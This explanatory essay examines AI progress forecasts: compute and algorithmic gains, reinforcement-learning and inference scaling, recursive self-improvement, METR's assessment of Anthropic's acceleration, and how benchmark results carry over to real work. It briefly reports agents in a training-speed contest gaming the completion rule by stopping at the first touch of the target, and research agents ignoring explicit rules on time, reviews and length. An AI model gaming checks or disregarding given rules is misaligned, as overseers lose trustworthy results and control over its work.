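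Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less compute, but nobody knows precisely how much less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 4-fold to 8-fold, depending on the models and the definition, and one of its intervals runs from no gain to 10-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of these gains. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they removed individual innovations from small models, the ones they tested accounted for less than 10-fold in total. The larger gains came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and from balancing model size and training data better. Both changes help more as compute increases. Together they made up 88% of the progress the researchers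 could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

In experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose. Results at larger scales had to be extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. If the extrapolation holds, a compute slowdown would hold back AI progress directly and also reduce algorithmic gains, because some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress appears only when developers train larger models.

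### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues turn a compute slowdown into dates. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

time horizon = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments:

increase in A per unit of time ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ reflects how much more experiments help, and β reflects how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments expand faster than ideas get harder to find, this fraction rises and A speeds up. If A gets too far ahead, the fraction falls. It settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

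growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Now let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% of extra training compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to that of compute. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon doubles 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grows 4-fold a year, or two doublings, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

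Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant γ on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, since each family uses the same methods at several sizes. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how much data each model had seen. The curves levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability about seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If γ declines as compute grows, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays would be longer still, with the delay for one-week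 tasks at 50% reliability increasing from two years to seven.

The model assumes that only compute for experiments improves algorithms, so even a huge staff of AI researchers would add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until AI-driven research takes off, if it does. Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

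The seven-month baseline is a more immediate problem, because horizons have grown much faster since 2024 without a matching jump in the growth of compute. The ratio between the two growth rates was therefore not constant. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If that horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2023, it will reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about September 2028. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections would then come too late to delay this milestone much.

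### The "scaling wall" of late 2024

Scaling has seemed to reach a limit before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead, after reports that larger pretraining runs no longer brought companies sufficient returns. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm the reports. The evidence was weak because developers had largely stopped publishing their models' sizes.

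People drew different conclusions from it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought that the scaling of pretraining had stalled. Ord agreed, but saw that developers had found other ways to use compute. Transformer argued that the race to scale up pretraining wasn't over. Before the headlines, AI as Normal Technology had warned that scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over, and that no one could tell which from the trend line.

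OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, before most of those headlines appeared. Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index then more than doubled. Pretraining may have been giving smaller returns, but anyone who concluded that AI progress as a whole was ending had mistaken one method for the whole field, the same error as in the aircraft forecast of 1932. This episode is the best evidence in AI for a chain of S-curves, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody outside the companies knows how far pretraining had flattened.

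### How far can reinforcement learning go?

Reinforcement learning has S-curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's pass rate on a fixed type of problem follows

pass rate = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate before this training, L is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the compute that yields half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

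The ceiling depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Developers who reach a ceiling can therefore sometimes raise it. The successful prediction covered only a doubling of compute, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such forecasts are more reliable for some training problems and tests than for others.

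Reinforcement learning may create new abilities or only make a model use its existing ones more often, in which case pretraining sets the limit. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the answer seemed to depend on the task. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. It was right on the first try more often, but on several tests, especially in mathematics, it solved fewer problems than the original model when both had 1,024 tries. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the original model. On one puzzle that the original rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

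Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that the early gains cannot be repeated as cheaply. OpenAI's charts for a mathematics contest suggest that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute per answer, or 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

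### What longer answers cost

Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that it costs money every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built on. On three benchmarks, between 63% and 92% of the improvement came from longer answers, and the rest from better performance at the same length. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that the returns are logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute again, and that the straight lines on charts with a logarithmic compute axis are the middle parts of S-curves.

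If agents can complete longer tasks only at increasing cost, time horizons will overstate what is affordable. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of a task by the time it would take a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as the software engineers in the comparison. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per human hour at the limit of its ability. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

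Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bigger tasks take more work for people as well as for AI. Suppose one model completes a one-hour task for $5 and its successor completes a four-hour task for $20. The cost quadruples, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both models cost about 4% as much as a person. This kind of progress can continue without making AI less competitive. Gains are unsustainable only if they come from spending a growing fraction of the human cost, and Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not.

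Ord accepts the same yardstick, so he and Greenblatt disagree about the facts. Greenblatt's graphs used invented data to illustrate the idea, and Ord's used real but doubtful prices for a handful of models. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a note by a METR researcher, offers some support for Greenblatt. Agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, which makes it less likely that lavish spending explains most of the progress.

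The slowdown that Ord's argument implied did not happen in 2026. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still rising by 14 points a year in November, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic falls only to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. Ord's arithmetic could still be right if other improvements made up for costlier reinforcement learning. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

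High costs are also a weaker barrier to misuse than to everyday business. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* notes that a single $100,000 query might be worth it if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. An attacker who needs only one way into a valuable network could reason similarly. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that the shift towards using more compute to answer queries may also undermine rules based on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models.

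### Can anyone forecast the next method?

On the chain-of-S-curves view, progress continues only if new methods keep arriving in time. AI as Normal Technology claims that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far the current method will go, what will replace it and when. Its own record on reasoning models is better than that. In 2024 it described how game-playing systems had improved by learning from their own attempts, and said this might also work for code generation. Developers went on to do something close to this. But it expected such fields to be exceptions, and did not suggest that the approach would more than double the pace of progress within months.

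A forecaster can fall back on the base rate of major changes. Alexander's landmarks include three since 2010: the transformer, chatbots and reasoning. If such changes arrive at random and at a constant rate, three in 16 years implies a 43% chance of another within three years and a 61% chance within five. Leaving out chatbots, which arguably changed how people used the models more than what the models could do, lowers the three-year figure to 31%.

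These numbers are rough because people choose landmarks in hindsight, and because far more researchers and money are devoted to finding the next method now than in 2010. The base rate also doesn't show how much a new method would help. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, while most of the smaller innovations they tested gave gains of less than 2-fold.

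## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The base rate of past breakthroughs is a fair guide only if the search for new methods continues at the same pace. That is becoming doubtful, because AI systems now do part of the searching. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production software. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the doubling time for capability could keep shrinking. But good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which works against this acceleration.

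### How strong the feedback must be

A simple equation describes this contest. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = c × A^m

Here dA/dt is the gain in efficiency per unit of time. The constant c covers everything that stays fixed, such as the number of researchers and chips, and the exponent m determines how much past gains help with new ones. Dividing dA/dt by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(m − 1). If m is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If m is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. If m is above 1, the rate rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential.

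In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.69, so that exponential growth doubles it every year.

| Years | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 6 | 20.6 | 64 | 7,423 |

After one year the highest value is about 10% above the lowest, but after six years it is 360 times as high. If m is 1.2, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 7.2 years.

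Diminishing returns lower m. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Feedback from AI adds a term, f, that works against it:

m = 1 − β + f

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate f by multiplying the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency by the percentage speed-up in algorithmic improvement from a 1% rise in capability. Progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or chips only if f is larger than β. In industries from farming to semiconductors, m has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research.

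Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI is to this point. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Under those assumptions, the feedback is strong enough if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive over that period. If that is right, their productivity rose 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen about ninefold.

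The engineers' estimates were probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and Cunningham and colleagues think later points have helped research more than earlier ones. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, since the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming.

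The exponent can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper makes the whole process 1.8 times cheaper, and making it a hundred times cheaper makes the whole process just under 2 times cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. On a graph, it would look like faster-than-exponential growth for a while, then fade as the unimproved step came to make up most of the cost.

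A measured speed-up alone therefore doesn't show that m has passed 1. A company that hires more researchers or buys more chips raises c, and its progress speeds up even if the feedback is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a different model and adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

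The most direct evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's findings at length, its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages and published a redacted version on 5 November.

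The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models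 make that argument much harder to defend.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range makes sense because a confidence interval for a trend line doesn't account for the possibility that the line measures the wrong thing.

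METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. It stressed that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. Employees told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

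METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

The result was higher than METR had expected, which suggests that its evaluators did not set out to confirm their own expectations. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's summary, explains that because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

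Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, though. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He shared many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

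### Other explanations for the speed-up

The speed-up is measured against Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, and METR lists reasons to think that growth was unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than in this baseline period, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. That is still substantial, but it is at the bottom of METR's confidence interval before any other correction.

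Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd (2026) raised this possibility about Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, months before METR's report, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the ECI. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what others have already worked out, but only until it draws level. Catching up could explain a good part of Anthropic's extra speed, since METR's estimate is only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. But the remaining 40% is an acceleration of the frontier as a whole.

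The choice of tests could also inflate the figure, because the AECI concentrates on easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues show how a feedback loop could improve such skills faster than others. Research on algorithms mostly requires what they call narrow capabilities, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. If better algorithms improve these skills much more than judgement or the ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings, AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

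METR also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, AI was taking over more research tasks, and AECI scores had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that increased inputs explain much of the speed-up. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of their argument, because a research budget also pays for staff, experiments and AI agents. Spending on agents has grown especially fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

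That spending is hard to classify. The agents are AI, so what they achieve counts as AI speeding up research, but the company has to pay for every hour of their work. If progress doubled because Anthropic ran many times more agents, it would have to keep adding agents for progress to keep accelerating. If progress doubled because each agent had become more useful, further improvements could come from the models themselves. The first case raises c in the feedback equation and the second raises f, but METR's 80% estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

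Revenue may create a slower feedback loop. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But this acceleration did not require either OpenAI or Anthropic to grow faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. It is uncertain whether Anthropic can keep up that rate once it earns most of the revenue.

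### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is not a twelvefold gain for the company

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence because it came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which people answered without much thought.

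Even if every answer were correct, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 50 days for the unchanged half and just over four for the rest. The whole project speeds up 1.85 times:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

If AI did half of a project's work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 80% of the work twelvefold, the project goes 3.75 times as fast, and at 95% it goes 7.7 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from the last tasks to be automated, so a company could see modest gains for a long time and then much larger ones.

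Labour is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, with most of the rest going to compute. Under a standard assumption in economics, an input's share of cost indicates how strongly output responds to it. Twelve times as much labour with the same number of chips would then multiply research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. Diminishing returns reduce the effect on progress further.

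Code output is a somewhat firmer basis for an estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating more and more of its development work to AI, and reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

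The discussion under Kwa's post explains why the eightfold figure is informative. Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code contributes little. One commenter's experience pointed to the second explanation, since their colleagues were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

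The part of the work that AI doesn't speed up may be shrinking, though. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison of Claude and human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If models become good at choosing what to try next, the calculation that leaves half of the work unchanged will be out of date.

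Other surveys give lower figures than the Slack polls. In May 2026, METR published a survey of technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because people can spend the saved time on tasks that weren't worth doing before. On one question, the workers estimated that AI let them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much in March 2027. METR suspects that these figures are also too high. Also in May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

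### Trials with software developers

Experiments should be more reliable than opinions. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' estimates of how much AI helped them were unreliable, which is one reason METR distrusts surveys.

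METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

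The apparent improvement from 19% longer to 18% shorter in less than a year is uncertain, because both intervals for the second trial include no effect. METR thinks the trial understated the benefit of AI because people had become unwilling to work without it. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

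If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the effect. Suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The average saving is 34%, but if developers submit only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the problem worse. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or ones in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

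Neither trial contradicts the finding at Anthropic, because the participants worked on open-source software with public tools from 2025, while Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models a year later. The trials also show that it has become hard to measure AI's effect on work by having people work without it.

### What agents achieve on their own

METR tested AI research without human help by measuring agents' expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an agent is better value than a person. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers cut the time to train a small language model to a fixed standard from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two in April 2026. METR gave six models a version from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, and 32 chips for experiments.

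In July, METR reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress in a contest to train a model faster. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". An exception was GPT-5.5's improvement to how the program loads data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Some of the rejected changes exploited the rule for when a run is finished, for example by stopping training the first time a model touched the target.

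The size of the expenditure horizon depends heavily on how much human effort a 1% gain is worth.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. It concluded that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the contest.

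For the feedback equation, the way returns diminish is more informative than the horizons. The better agents gained about the same amount from each doubling of their budget, so the second $5,000 bought no more improvement than the $2,500 before it. They found the easy improvements quickly and then ran short of ideas. Human contributors had much steadier returns. As they cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the effort needed for each further 1% reduction hardly changed.

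Taken literally, this steadiness means that β was close to zero, so even weak feedback from AI would push m above 1. METR doubts that the steadiness would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, because contributors could import techniques that others had already invented. Once they had used those up, the cost rose about twelvefold. An estimate of β based only on data from before or after that rise would have missed it.

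The contest is also a poor stand-in for an AI company. Its model is tiny, everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, and checking a result takes minutes. METR tested agents alone, but the speed-up it later found at Anthropic came mostly from people working with AI. People and AI together could do much better than either alone, although METR's first developer trial shows that they can also do worse.

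### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold that the company reaches if it observes or expects a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR reviewed the public report and a private version and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. When METR published its own assessment in November, its researcher Ajeya Cotra commented that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

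On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company can therefore accept that AI will soon accelerate progress dramatically without agreeing with Cotra that it already has.

If feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, a company that waits for clear measurements may act too late. A threshold that includes expectations could let the company act sooner, but expectations are harder to check than test scores. Whether progress at Anthropic will accelerate further depends largely on how close the company is to running short of ideas, data or compute for experiments, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those bottlenecks.

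## How well do test results carry over to real work?

METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on well-specified tasks, which suit tests. Ordinary work is messier, and agents that finish day-long programming tasks still overlook a school pick-up or recommend paying the same bill twice. One reason is that a 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model fails half the time. Another is that test tasks lack much of what makes a job hard.

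### Reliability under a constant failure rate

Toby Ord has fitted a simple model to METR's results. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

The agent completes a task of length h half the time and a task twice as long a quarter of the time. The length at which it succeeds with probability p is

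horizon at success rate p = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table applies this to a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 93 min |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 44 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 25 s |

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 50% horizon implied 93 minutes. METR (2026) revised its task suite soon afterwards and changed the definitions or time estimates of 53 existing tasks, but the mismatch remained. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR measured 70 minutes.

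Assuming a constant failure rate therefore makes Opus 4.5 look too reliable on short tasks, and makes it look worse on long tasks than METR's fitted curve does. The last column below is for an invented agent whose 50% horizon is 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the other 60%.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Mixture of two failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
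| 27 min | 94% | 80% | 81% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 16 h | 10% | 33% | 34% |

The mixture matches METR's curve closely, so the simple model's main error may be treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since they differed sharply between tasks of about the same length. An agent that lacks a skill or piece of knowledge that a task requires will fail, however short the task is.

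Failures on very short tasks also explain much of the mismatch. Without them, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of nine hours. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, not far from METR's figure of over two hours. Some of these failures may come from faulty tasks. If they are real, an agent that fails 2% of even the simplest jobs can't reach 99% reliability on any task.

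Requiring higher reliability pushes a forecast later. Under the simple model, raising success from 50% to 99% on tasks of a given length requires a 69-fold longer horizon, or about six doublings. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that takes 2.2 years. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 implies eleven doublings and four years, but the curve shouldn't be trusted that far from the data, since it puts the model's 99% horizon at an implausible seven seconds.

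### What the tests leave out

Witkin quotes five differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgement it needs. Agents do not have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks make them conserve a limited resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. The instructions are also unusually clear. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that most of METR's tasks need very little background, whereas working engineers constantly rely on unwritten context.

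METR tried to measure these differences with a "messiness" score from 0 to 16. The tasks that take people at least a minute average 3.2, and none scores above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In METR's original data, from early 2025, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are the most realistic. According to Second Thoughts, METR responds that its findings are fairly consistent across levels of messiness. Both can be right if messiness lowers success rates without slowing their growth. The 30% figure is also out of date, because the best model in that data had a horizon of only about 50 minutes. But METR's response covers only messiness scores up to 8, so applying the same trend to work as messy as a research paper is an extrapolation.

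Two of Witkin's other objections concern the tests themselves. The first is that METR paid its human testers by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Bonuses partly offset this. Everyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest also received the full hourly rate times that average. If three people succeed in two, four and six hours, the fastest and the slowest each earn eight hours' pay.

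Memorised answers are a more serious concern. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR had taken from its main collection. Eleven had published solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public. A model that had seen the answers would do better on some tasks and no better on others, which would distort the trend as well as the level. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40% when the published tasks are removed, which shows how large the effect could be, though memorisation may not be the cause.

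Marcus objects to what people infer from the graph. He argues that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance, and that a 16-hour horizon in software does not mean a model can do most things people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. He expected Claude Mythos Preview to complete under 20% of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online freelance work. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to the models. That matters for predicting how long progress will last, but much less for judging danger, since an attacker can use the tools too.

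METR had already conceded part of this by publishing 80% horizons and warning that its tasks are mostly about software. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tasks METR added in November and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

Kapoor's own group has tested open-ended work more directly. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent investigates the same question as an existing study, and the study's authors judge the result. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked for six days and produced two papers, and the original authors rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents also ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring, how often to ask for reviews and how long the papers could be.

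### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that employees wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at the company's researchers' requests between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

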